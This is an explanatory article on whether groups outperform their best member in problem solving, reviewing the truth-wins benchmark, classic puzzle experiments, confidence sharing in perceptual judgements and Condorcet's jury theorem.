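# Teams versus individuals at finding the truth in hard or adversarial problems

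## What it means for a team to beat its best member

Researchers who study group problem solving test whether people find correct answers more often when they reason together than when they reason alone. *Enhancing Team Performance*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, lists German educators among the first to ask this. They wanted to know how much homework pupils should do together and how much alone. Psychologists have since studied the question with students solving puzzles, economists with people playing strategic games, and computer scientists with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can exchange answers and revise them roughly as a committee does. The question is most pressing for hard problems and for adversarial ones, where somebody gains if the team goes wrong.

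Simply comparing teams with individuals is misleading, because a team is more likely to include someone who can solve the problem alone. Suppose one person in five can solve a riddle. A team of four then contains at least one solver about 59 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a person drawn at random. The team has that advantage even if its members never say anything useful to each other, and it also uses four people's time. Laughlin (2011) writes in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* that experiments have established that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals. To interpret that claim, a reader needs to know which individuals he means, and how many of them.

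### Shaw's puzzles and the truth-wins benchmark

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw published an experiment that psychologists cited for decades as evidence for groups. She randomly formed five same-sex groups of four from half of a social psychology class, and the other 21 students worked alone. Everyone tried three transport puzzles in the same order. In one, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there too. In another, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two. All the missionaries but only one cannibal can row, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries. The last was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of three discs to a new position, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger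 disc on a smaller one.

In Shaw's study, groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and individuals in 5 of 63. She attributed the groups' higher success rate to interaction among their members. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) asked how well her groups should have done if that interaction had contributed nothing.

The calculation is short. Let p be the probability that a person working alone solves the problem, so that 1 − p is the probability of failure. If r people work independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^r. At least one of them therefore succeeds with probability

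1 − (1 − p)^r.

In psychology, the truth-wins benchmark, or Lorge-Solomon baseline, is the success rate a team would have if it solved every problem that at least one of its members could solve alone. If each of three members independently has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the benchmark is about 0.66. A team of three that solves half of such problems does far better than an individual, but its success rate is still almost a quarter below the benchmark.

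Lorge and Solomon put Shaw's figures for individuals into the formula, with r = 4:

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Benchmark for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Most of the groups' apparent advantage disappears on the husbands puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi. Groups still beat the benchmark on all three puzzles, but the gap was statistically significant only on the missionaries puzzle (p = 0.029, against 0.38 and 0.43 for the other two).

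These are weak tests. With five groups, one success more or less changes the group rate by 20 points, which is more than the whole gap on the husbands or the Tower of Hanoi. The missionaries benchmark is zero because none of 21 people solved the problem alone, but the true p is surely a little above zero, and at 5 per cent the benchmark would already be 19 per cent. Still, p would have to be 20 per cent to make a group rate of 60 per cent unremarkable, and then the chance of 21 individual failures in a row would be under one in a hundred. Working together may well have helped those groups.

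Lorge and Solomon suggested two possible explanations. Groups may have learned more from one puzzle to the next, since two groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, while no individual solved more than one. Or the puzzles may come in stages, and different members can manage different stages. On the husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, and no group did. Suppose 15 per cent of people can do both stages of a two-stage puzzle, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second, and 55 per cent neither. Groups of four that pool these abilities perfectly would then succeed 61 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent that Shaw saw. Lorge and Solomon chose those percentages to fit, so the match is weak evidence for this explanation. Still, a team can exceed the truth-wins benchmark if its members can each do a different part of a problem that none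 of them could solve alone.

So the reanalysis removed the evidence that talking had helped Shaw's groups much, but it did not show that talking had hurt them. Lorge and Solomon used a one-sided test, which did not test for harm, because they did not expect a majority who could not solve a problem to stop a minority who could in her groups.

Other data were unfavourable to teams. In a 1992 review quoted in Cooper and Kagel's *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2004), the psychologist James Davis wrote that freely interacting groups "very rarely exceed, sometimes match, and usually fall below" the baseline. The National Academies chapter reaches much the same conclusion about ad hoc teams, and adds that some experienced groups organised for the task also fell short. It also notes that there had been little research on groups with proper training. In later experiments, groups beat the baseline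 on some puzzles, so the conclusion holds only for the usual case.

### Independence and recognition

The formula rests on two assumptions, and both fail often enough to matter.

One assumption is that members succeed or fail independently. People with the same schooling tend to get stuck in the same places, and a team of identical members would have a benchmark of p, whatever its size. Averaging across problems can easily lead to a related mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of people can solve half of the problems in a set and nobody can solve the other half. The average success rate is 30 per cent, from which the formula gives 66 per cent for a team of three. The correct figure is 47 per cent, because extra members don't help with the impossible half. Anyone who computes the benchmark from pooled scores will set it too high and judge teams too harshly.

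The other assumption is that the team recognises and adopts the right answer once somebody proposes it. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018) tested the recognition part in *The more the merrier?*. They gave 296 people online one of two kinds of problem on a network of points. Some had to find a closed loop that visits every point exactly once. Others had to pick a winning move in a game in which two players take turns extending a path and the first to reach a dead end loses. The hard versions of the two problems were about equally hard to solve, and fewer than one in five participants solved the one they were given. A proposed loop is easier to check, because anyone can trace it, whereas checking a winning move means working through the opponent's replies, one's own replies to those, and so on.

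After solving the problem alone, each participant saw a correct solution, a wrong one and their own, and accepted or rejected each. Among people who had failed the hard loop problem, 88 per cent accepted the correct solution, compared with 36 per cent of those who had failed the hard game. Those who had failed the game also rejected the wrong solution only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for those who had failed the loop problem.

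Amir and colleagues then simulated groups that decide by majority. On the loop problem, performance kept improving as groups grew. On the game, it peaked at 12 members and then declined, because adding members made a group more likely to include a solver but also to outvote one. The simulated members could not argue, so the result is hard to apply to real teams, where a solver might walk the others through the moves. But it does show that a member's correct answer helps the team only to the extent that the others can tell it is correct, which the benchmark leaves out.

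### Which best member?

Researchers compare two kinds of group to separate the effect of interaction from the effect of numbers. An interacting group works on the problem together, while a nominal group is the same number of people who work alone and are grouped only for analysis. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) say a team shows weak synergy if it does better than a randomly chosen member of a nominal group, and strong synergy if it does better than the best member. They read earlier work as showing that interacting groups often achieve weak synergy but rarely strong synergy.

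"Best member" can mean the person with the highest total score or whichever member is right on each question, and a good deal of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from this ambiguity. Suppose three people answer ten questions alone and get six, five and four right. On eight of the questions, at least one of them is right. If they then get seven right as a team, they beat their average member, who got five, and their top scorer, who got six, but fall short of the truth-wins standard, which credits them with all eight.

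A manager assigning work can only choose whoever did best before. Almaatouq and colleagues choose the same way, picking the best member of each nominal group by performance in an earlier round of tasks. This test is easier for a team to pass than a comparison with the top scorer chosen in hindsight, because the person picked in advance may have an off day, while luck helps decide who ends up with the top score. Truth-wins is harder still over a series of problems, because it lets the "best member" change from one question to the next. On a single problem that people either solve or fail, the two hindsight standards are the same, because the top scorer is anyone who solved it.

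The difference is large in practice. In 1989 Larry Michaelsen and colleagues reported that 215 of 222 student teams had outscored their best member on course tests. Scott Tindale and James Larson replied in 1992 that groups never reached truth-wins when the answers were counted question by question. Both findings can be true, because a team that lets each member answer what he or she knows will easily outscore any one of them in total, but may still reject some answers that a member had right.

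In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner named that shortfall process loss, meaning the performance a group loses because of how its members work together. Some of the loss comes from reduced effort, since people pull less hard on a rope and clap less loudly when only the group's total is visible. Some comes from coordination, as when people in a brainstorming session cannot produce ideas while someone else is talking. Members may also give up a correct answer because the rest are confident of a wrong one. A team's distance from the benchmark measures only the net result, since the same conversation can make the team lose one correct answer and find another. In a 1982 review of the experiments, Gayle Hill found support for Steiner's account and some signs of process gain.

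### When a team can tell that an answer is right

How much a team loses depends heavily on the kind of problem. Psychologists distinguish eureka problems, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise, from judgemental tasks. The Tower of Hanoi is a eureka problem because, as Cooper and Kagel point out, a few sentences are enough to explain the method, and anyone can see that it has worked. Deciding how much risk to take with an investment is a judgemental task. Teams and individuals choose differently, but nobody can say that either choice is correct. Cooper and Kagel also count a task as judgemental if it has a correct answer that an untrained person is very unlikely to find. The truth-wins standard makes no sense for tasks without a correct answer, and it is doubtful for tasks whose correct answer nobody on the team could recognise.

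Between these poles lies a scale, and the usual word for it is demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986:

- The members agree on a system in which to reason, such as arithmetic or the rules of a language.
- They have enough information to solve the problem within that system.
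- Members who do not have the answer know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
- The member who has the answer has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

Only the first two are mostly about the problem. The others concern the people, so the same puzzle can be demonstrable in one team and not in another. Motivation is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where students have little reason to hold back. Nate Meikle, who studies teams in organisations, told Niccum (2022) that at work he might want both to get the right answer and to please his boss. Even in the laboratory, researchers have mostly inferred from the results that correct members demonstrated their solution. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, observe that few studies had watched the groups talk, so it remained unclear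 how far correct members show the others their solution.

### Three kinds of adversary

An adversary can threaten a team's answer from several positions, and the word "adversarial" covers all of them.

The adversary may be an opponent outside the team. In Cooper and Kagel's experiments, two people jointly play a monopolist who wants to keep a rival out of the market. The rival takes no part in their discussion and so can't disrupt it, but he makes the right answer harder to find because the best move depends on what he will infer from it. Cooper and Kagel apply the truth-wins benchmark to this game because they argue that recognizing this dependence is a eureka insight. They concede that the fit is imperfect because a real opponent's replies vary, and the reward for a clever move varies with them.

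A deceiver on the team, or among the sources it relies on, undermines the team's discussion. If one member of the team of three with p = 0.3 is a liar, only two people are looking for the answer, so the benchmark drops from 0.66 to 0.51 before the liar has said anything. The team then also has more trouble recognizing the right answer, because a liar, unlike someone making an honest mistake, deliberately picks the wrong answer that the others are most likely to believe.

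The conflict may also be deliberate, as in a courtroom, where opposed advocates address a judge who knows that they want different verdicts. A debate protocol uses this arrangement to find the truth. Two advocates, who may be AI systems, argue for opposed answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The judge is in the same position as the member without the answer in Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. It is an open question whether an advocate for the right answer can get the judge to recognise it while an equally able opponent argues that it is wrong.

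## Logic and number puzzles, where a right answer can be shown

In logic and number puzzles, a person who finds the right answer can easily show others that it is right. Some of the best results for teams come from two of these puzzles, a problem about four cards and a code that solvers crack by posing sums.

### The four-card problem

The psychologist Peter Wason devised his selection task in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The solver must say which cards to turn over to find out whether it is true that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

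Only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break the rule. The solver must turn over the A, because it might have an odd number on its back. The K doesn't matter, because the rule doesn't apply to consonants. Many people choose the 4, but it can't break the rule whatever is on its back. The solver must also turn over the 7, because a vowel on its back would break the rule. Most people who work alone miss the correct answer, which is the A and the 7.

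In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates, 32 of whom worked alone while the rest discussed it in 20 groups of five or six. Three of the individuals (9 per cent) chose the right two cards, as did 15 of the groups (75 per cent). If a group succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the task alone, the expected success rate would be 39 per cent for groups of five and 45 per cent for groups of six. The groups beat this "truth-wins" benchmark by at least 30 points, so some of them must have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

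The weak point is that only 32 individuals were tested. If about 22 per cent of such students could solve the task alone, the benchmark would be about 75 per cent and the groups would only have matched it. A sample of 32 would then contain three or fewer solvers about one time in 18, which is unlikely but quite possible. Later experiments found smaller gains. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), 9 per cent of individuals and 50 per cent of groups answered correctly. That group figure is above the benchmark for any group of up to seven. Hugo Mercier and colleagues found 20 and 63 per cent in 2016, and their group figure is roughly the chance that at least one of four or five people working alone would solve the task. Groups reliably do far better than individuals on this task, but how far they exceed the benchmark depends on the sample.

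Maciejovsky and Budescu also replaced the friendly conversation with competitive auctions, in which the participants' interests conflicted. People learned as much from the auctions as from group discussion, and they applied what they had learned to new reasoning problems. The researchers credit the pooling of information and the feedback from payoffs. So people may not need a common goal to learn from each other on a puzzle like this, at least when a wrong answer soon costs them money.

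### Ten letters for ten digits

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues used a longer puzzle, in which the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order. On each trial the solver proposes a sum, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solver then guesses what one letter stands for, and the experimenter says whether the guess is right. The solver tries to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

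Suppose the answer to A + B is DG. Two different digits add to at most 17, so D must be 1. Anyone who can add will accept that argument as soon as they hear it. Some sums are also much more informative than others. The ten digits add to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters learns immediately which letters stand for 4 and 5.

The main finding is the title of a 2002 paper by Laughlin, Bonner and Miner, *Groups perform better than the best individuals on Letters-to-Numbers problems*. In a follow-up, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) varied the size of the group. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and they proposed more complex sums. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals, according to Jarrett's (2006) summary, *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, which gives the number of students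 as 760.

Groups of four and five were no faster than groups of three. Groups of five were still faster than their best member, but this lead probably narrows as groups grow, because the best of five individuals should usually be faster than the best of three.

In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) ran a smaller version of Laughlin's experiment with the same instructions and published more detail. Thirty students worked alone, 30 in pairs and 30 in threes. They had ten trials to solve the code, and anyone who failed got a score of 11.

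| | Individuals | Pairs | Threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trials needed | 9.67 | 8.87 | 6.7 |
| Average for the best of as many individuals | – | 8.87 | 8.5 |
| Share that posed the same sum twice in some form | 60% | 53% | 20% |
| Letters that a solver could have identified, per trial | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.64 |

Groups of three beat the best of three individuals by almost two trials, even though Wiley and Jensen used the harder standard of picking the best individuals in hindsight. Pairs only equalled the best of two. There were only ten groups of three, but the result agrees with Laughlin's much larger study.

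The last two rows suggest why the threes did better. They seldom used a trial on a sum equivalent to one they had already posed, such as F − B = A after A + B = F, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also chose sums that revealed more of the code. In an earlier study, Wiley had seen students working in pairs passively accept much of what their partners said. A third person may make an objection more likely. Threes also seemed to make better use of a single member who was good at maths. Pairs with one such member did no better than pairs with none, but only nine pairs and four threes had exactly one, so this evidence is weak.

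Groups' advantage can't come entirely from being more likely to include someone who thinks of using long sums. Laughlin's team tested something close to this explanation by telling both individuals and groups of three which strategy to use. Solvers did best when told to add all ten letters, but groups generally still needed fewer trials than the best of three individuals.

Groups did worse when Laughlin's team asked them to discover a rule. Usually in this task, the experimenter lays out playing cards that follow a hidden pattern, and solvers test their guesses by proposing the next card. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four separate individuals. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting implausible rules, but only the second-best at finding the correct one. This is probably because a member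 can prove a rule wrong by pointing to one card that doesn't fit, but can't prove a rule right, since many rules can fit the same cards.

### Arguments or confidence

A group member who has solved a problem may persuade the others by argument or just by sounding sure. The two are hard to separate because people who are right also tend to be more confident. In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek gave pairs some easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer. Of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong, seven adopted the wrong answer.

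In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence by printing the arguments on paper, without a voice or face to convey confidence. They used problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

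Forty-two students in Paris each worked on three such problems, reading an argument from an earlier participant after each one. People who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Nobody switched from right to wrong in the 35 cases where that was possible.

A larger online experiment used a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly answer that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave this answer, 65 (39 per cent) switched after reading one argument for the right one, and 62 of them could then justify it. All 19 people who had solved the puzzle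 kept their answer after reading an argument against it.

Confidence made no significant difference to whether people who were wrong switched. Among the more confident half, 42 per cent did, against 36 per cent of the less confident half. Trouche and colleagues also checked that people were following the logic and not just responding to persuasive wording. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same arguments. Only one of the 26 people who had the right answer gave it up.

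They then had students at the University of Neuchâtel solve the puzzle about Linda, first alone and then in groups of three to five. Because they knew everyone's first answer, they could count the groups that contained a solver instead of estimating the number with a formula. Of the 22 groups they analysed, 11 had at least one solver, and all 11 ended with the right answer. In five of these, a lone solver persuaded companions who had all given the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, no solver was the group's most confident member.

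Three groups without a solver also found the answer, so 14 of 22 groups (64 per cent) succeeded, against a benchmark of 50 per cent by direct count. The formula would have hidden this gain, because about 22 per cent of these students solved the puzzle alone, which gives a benchmark of 63 per cent for groups of four. Trouche and colleagues left out one group that failed although a member had been right, because its members had objected that widowers and people in civil unions might count as neither married nor unmarried. If that group is counted as a failure, the groups are still ahead, with 14 successes against 12 groups that had a solver.

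On two arithmetic problems, groups of ten-year-olds also usually adopted the right answer if one member had found it, but they did so less often on a third problem, about a stamp collector. Trouche and colleagues adapted the stamp problem from an old puzzle in which a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, since he pays out $140 and takes in $160, but people often say $10. On the first two problems, 14 of the 15 groups that had a solver settled on the right answer. On the stamp problem, 8 of 13 did, and confident children who were wrong often persuaded their group. Pairs of adults had the same trouble with the horse problem in 1967.

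Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child who understood the problem may still have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. It may also matter that adding up the payments proves the answer without showing what is wrong with the rival argument that the man loses $10 when he buys the horse back. The other children then have two arguments that sound right.

Trouche and colleagues chose their problems because these gave arguments the best chance of winning. They also left out people who had reached the right answer without a good reason and so couldn't have explained it. Their experiments therefore show that people can judge a short, decisive argument on its merits and ignore how confident anyone is. They don't show how often people do so with longer or messier arguments, and the result with the stamps suggests that the ability fails before arguments get much longer or messier.

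### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier had a stake in a larger theory, which he and the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). The theory tries to explain why people reason so badly in experiments if the purpose of reasoning is to reach the truth. Mercier and Sperber propose that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments that others use on us. This ability would be valuable to a species that depends on communication and is vulnerable to misinformation.

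The prediction for groups depends on a difference between producing arguments and evaluating them. When people produce arguments, they mostly look for support for what they already think, and they accept weak support. They are more demanding when someone else tries to change their mind. A person working alone on Wason's four-card task finds a reason for choosing the 4 and stops there. In a group, somebody who chose differently has a motive to attack that reason. Mercier concludes in a later review that outcomes improve with more debate and conflict between opinions, because people then spend more of their effort on evaluation. *Reasoning as a social competence*, another essay on the theory, opens by illustrating it with the gap between individuals and groups on Wason's task.

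The experiments with printed arguments fit this well, since people who had failed to produce the right argument often recognised it when they saw it. The three Neuchâtel groups that succeeded without a solver fit less well, because all their members had started from the same wrong answer and had no disagreement to discuss. Perhaps having to explain an answer aloud is sometimes enough to make people doubt it.

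The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepted much of the evidence, including that people often only construct arguments for their first intuition. He also allowed that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but wrote that if so, it later took on another function and now supports reflective thinking and decisions with serious consequences. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Argumentation*, replied that their account already gives reasoning a role in finding the truth, because people use it to evaluate arguments as well as to persuade. They also defended the claim that people reason better in groups.

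Someone deciding whether to use a team mainly needs to know whether people can examine their own first answer as severely as a stranger's. If training can teach them to, a good solitary reasoner needs a team much less. The experiments with untrained students don't settle this question, and they provide very little evidence on the broader dispute about what reasoning evolved for.

### Puzzles on which teams gained little

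Economists have found puzzles with checkable answers on which teams did no better than individuals. Charness, Cooper and Grossman (2015), in *Silence is Golden*, used nonograms, grids in which the solver uses numbers beside each row and column to work out which cells to mark. The numbers give the lengths of the runs of marked cells. Participants first tried five small grids alone. They then had nine minutes for each of five larger grids, which 68 people worked on alone and 364 in teams of four.

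In each team, only the leader could mark cells and submit a solution. The three followers saw the leader's grid in real time and could send chat messages, and all four earned the same for a solution. Individuals and teams both solved 61 to 62 per cent of the puzzles. If four people had each worked on their own copy of a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solved it would have been about 98 per cent by the formula, or somewhat lower because the puzzles varied in difficulty. Teams were also slower, finishing within half the allowed time on 11 per cent of puzzles, against 29 per cent for individuals.

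Part of that gap comes from the design. In about half of the team sessions, the experimenters chose as leaders the people who had done worst on the small grids, because they feared that able leaders would ignore the chat. After a statistical correction for ability, individuals were still about 12 percentage points more likely than teams to finish quickly. With the same correction, teams solved a slightly larger share of puzzles within nine minutes, but the difference was not clearly significant.

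Teams that sent more messages did worse. When messages cost a penny each, teams sent far fewer, and their chance of a quick solution rose by about 12 percentage points. A team's success depended heavily on its leader's ability and hardly at all on its followers'. Weak leaders still benefited from having followers. Among people who had solved fewer than two of the small grids, 30 per cent of attempts succeeded when they worked alone and 58 per cent when they led a team.

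So a team can fall far short of the truth-wins benchmark on a puzzle whose solution anyone can check. Unlike the four-card problem, a nonogram can't be solved with a single insight. It takes dozens of small deductions, and a capable leader can often make the next one in the time it takes to read a message about it. The benchmark also assumes that every member tries to solve the problem, but in these teams only the leader could properly do so, because the followers had no grid of their own.

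The scoring matters too. Laughlin's groups had to save trials, so three people could argue over a sum until they found a good one and still use only one trial. In the nonogram experiment, the time a team spent talking counted. If Laughlin had scored his groups by time, their lead over the best individual might have been smaller or might have vanished.

Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014), in *Effort and Performance*, got a better result from teams, though the teams still did not outperform their best member. Participants chose between options that each paid $20 if a bead drawn at random was one of the option's listed colours. With 8 lime, 36 pink, 45 white and 11 green beads, an option covering lime, pink and green wins 55 times in 100, and one covering only white and green wins 56 times. The correct method is to add up the beads, but many people pick the option that covers the most colours.

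Besedeš and colleagues had 30 people work alone and put another 30 in groups of three that shared a payoff but could not talk. Each member of these silent groups filled in a separate booklet, and one booklet, chosen at random, decided what all three earned. Another 30 groups of three talked face to face and made joint choices. Individuals chose the best option in 72 per cent of tasks, members of silent groups in 67 per cent, and talking groups in 87 per cent. In the most complex tasks, members of silent groups dropped to 47 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for individuals. The researchers attribute this to free riding, because the work got harder but each member's booklet still had only a one-in-three chance of counting.

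Conversation more than made up for any such loss of effort. Groups that talked did only about as well as the best of three people would have done alone, and they fell short of the truth-wins benchmark, which is about 98 per cent for three people who each succeed 72 per cent of the time.

The groups probably could not have beaten a strong best member by much on the bead problem. Once one person sees that the method is to add up the beads, he or she can do the remaining arithmetic alone, and the others can only catch slips. In the letters-to-numbers task, however, even the best individuals kept choosing poor sums, so a partner had another chance on every trial to suggest a better one.

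## Judgements whose correctness cannot be shown

Many questions have a right answer that nobody present can prove. Two people who disagree about which of two flashes was brighter, for example, can only tell each other what they saw and how sure they are. A larger group can also count votes. Whether a group beats its best member on such questions depends on how reliably confidence and votes indicate the right answer.

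The truth-wins benchmark suits these tasks badly because it includes lucky guesses. On a question with two possible answers, the benchmark for two people who tossed coins would be 75 per cent. Researchers usually compare a pair with its better member instead.

### Two people and a faint signal

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays in quick succession, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display had six striped patches in a circle, and one patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the odd patch. The partners then compared answers and, if they disagreed, talked until they settled on one. The experimenters then told them which answer was right.

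A person's sensitivity, s, measures how small a difference in contrast they can detect. Someone with twice the sensitivity does equally well with half the difference. The researchers predicted a pair's sensitivity from those of its members, s1 and s2, using four formulas, each with a different assumption about what the partners manage to tell each other. The last two columns apply each formula to someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a good partner (0.8) or a poor one (0.2).

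| What the partners share | Sensitivity of the pair | With a good partner | With a poor partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s1 + s2)/2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Choices, with feedback that shows who is better | the larger of s1 and s2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choices and confidence | (s1 + s2)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| What each saw and how reliable each is | √(s1² + s2²) | 1.28 | 1.02 |

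Only the confidence formula fitted the results whenever partners could talk. In this model, a person's confidence on a trial is the difference in contrast they perceived, divided by the typical size of their errors. The partners in effect add their confidences, with opposite signs if they disagree. Averaged over many trials, the total is proportional to s1 + s2. Each person's confidence has a random error of size 1, and two independent errors of that size combine to √2 rather than 2, because they sometimes cancel. Dividing the average total by the combined error gives (s1 + s2)/√2.

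If s1 belongs to the better member, the pair beats that member only when (s1 + s2)/√2 is greater than s1. This requires s2 to be more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times s1.

If the better member of a pair is right 84 per cent of the time at a given difference in contrast, a partner who is right 79 per cent of the time should raise the pair's accuracy to 90 per cent. With a partner who is right 58 per cent of the time, the pair should reach only 80 per cent, so the better member would do well to ignore him. He is less confident on average, but his confidence fluctuates from trial to trial as much as hers does. Combining it with hers therefore contributes as much error as her own does, but very little information.

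Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities were clearly more sensitive together than their better member was alone, which counts as strong synergy. In an experiment with 11 other pairs, the researchers sometimes secretly added visual noise to one partner's display. On those trials, the pairs did no better than the partner with the clearer view. In most cases where the weaker partner had less than 0.4 of the other's sensitivity, the pair did worse than the stronger partner.

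Pairs needed to talk to gain from working together, but they didn't need feedback. Fourteen pairs who learned each other's choices but could not discuss them did no better than their better member, even though the experimenters told them the right answer after every trial. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers still gained. These are small samples. The partners in the noise experiment also didn't know that one of them had a handicap, so they had little chance to compensate for it.

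Partners need not exchange arguments, or even words. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* applies the same formula to pairs who communicated by touch. Partners do seem to benefit from expressing confidence in the same way. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Fusaroli and colleagues found that pairs gained more accuracy when they talked about confidence in more similar ways.

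### Taking the more confident answer

If partners gain by sharing confidence, a researcher might get the same gain by collecting confidence ratings without any conversation. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tried this with the same visual task. Thirty-eight people worked alone and rated their confidence in every answer on a scale from 50 to 100 per cent. He then matched people of similar accuracy into 19 pairs. He adjusted the ratings because some people are always surer than others, and took the more confident member's answer on each trial.

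The resulting answers were right 69.9 per cent of the time, against 67.8 per cent for the better members, and 18 of the 19 pairs improved. Adding a third person raised the figure to 71.9 per cent. The rule also beat the better member on questions about which of two European countries had the larger area or population. So a group whose members never interact can outperform its best member, provided that somebody records how sure each person is.

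Koriat then showed people drawings and asked which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. He deliberately included many drawings that most people judged wrongly.

| Share of correct answers | Questions that most people got right | Questions that most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident answer | 86% | 20% |
| Better member's answer | 82% | 27% |
| Less confident answer | 79% | 32% |

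On the misleading questions, the more confident answer was right only 25 per cent of the time, less often than the worse member's answer. Koriat argues that people answer from a sample of the clues that come to mind and feel confident if those clues agree. Since most people draw on much the same clues, confidence depends on how popular an answer is rather than whether it is true. Popular answers are usually right, so confidence is usually a good guide to accuracy. For example, someone who says that the capital of Norway is Oslo will tend to be surer than someone who says Copenhagen. But if two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is more likely to be wrong.

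These figures imply that the more confident answer is more likely to be right than the better member's answer, as long as fewer than about one in three questions mislead most people. Most sets of everyday questions probably meet that condition. But someone who could tell which questions were misleading would have little need for the rule.

The people in these pairs never met, so Koriat had to assume that the more confident person would also win a real discussion. He pursued the idea in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (2015). According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, his work shows that partners keep relying on confidence even when it misleads them.

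Conversation still has some advantage over the rule. *Does interaction matter?* reports that the rule was as accurate as discussion for partners of nearly equal reliability but less accurate for unequal ones. People who talk can judge how far to trust each other's confidence. They probably don't adjust enough, since *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) reports that partners of unequal ability tend to weight their opinions too equally.

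Koriat also paired people with themselves by having them repeat the drawings task a week later and taking whichever of their two answers they had been surer of. On questions that most people got right, the surer answer beat the less sure one by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for pairs of different people. A second answer helps less when it tends to be wrong on the same questions as the first, and one person's two answers were strongly correlated (0.63), while those of two different people were almost independent (0.02).

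### Counting votes

Groups can also decide by majority vote, ignoring how confident each member is. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how well this should do when one of two answers is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

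Suppose three voters are each right with probability p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. With eleven such voters this probability rises to 0.75, and with 101 it rises to 0.98.

The truth-wins benchmark for the three voters is 0.936. Majority voting falls 0.288 short of this, which is the probability that exactly one voter is right and the other two outvote him. If the voters differ in ability, the group can also do better by letting its best member decide than by taking a vote. For example, if one voter is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time.

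When each voter's chance of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If that chance is 0.4, a majority of three voters chooses the right answer 35 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 does so 25 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 2 per cent of the time. Koriat's misleading drawings were questions of this kind, and a large group voting on them would have got nearly all of them wrong.

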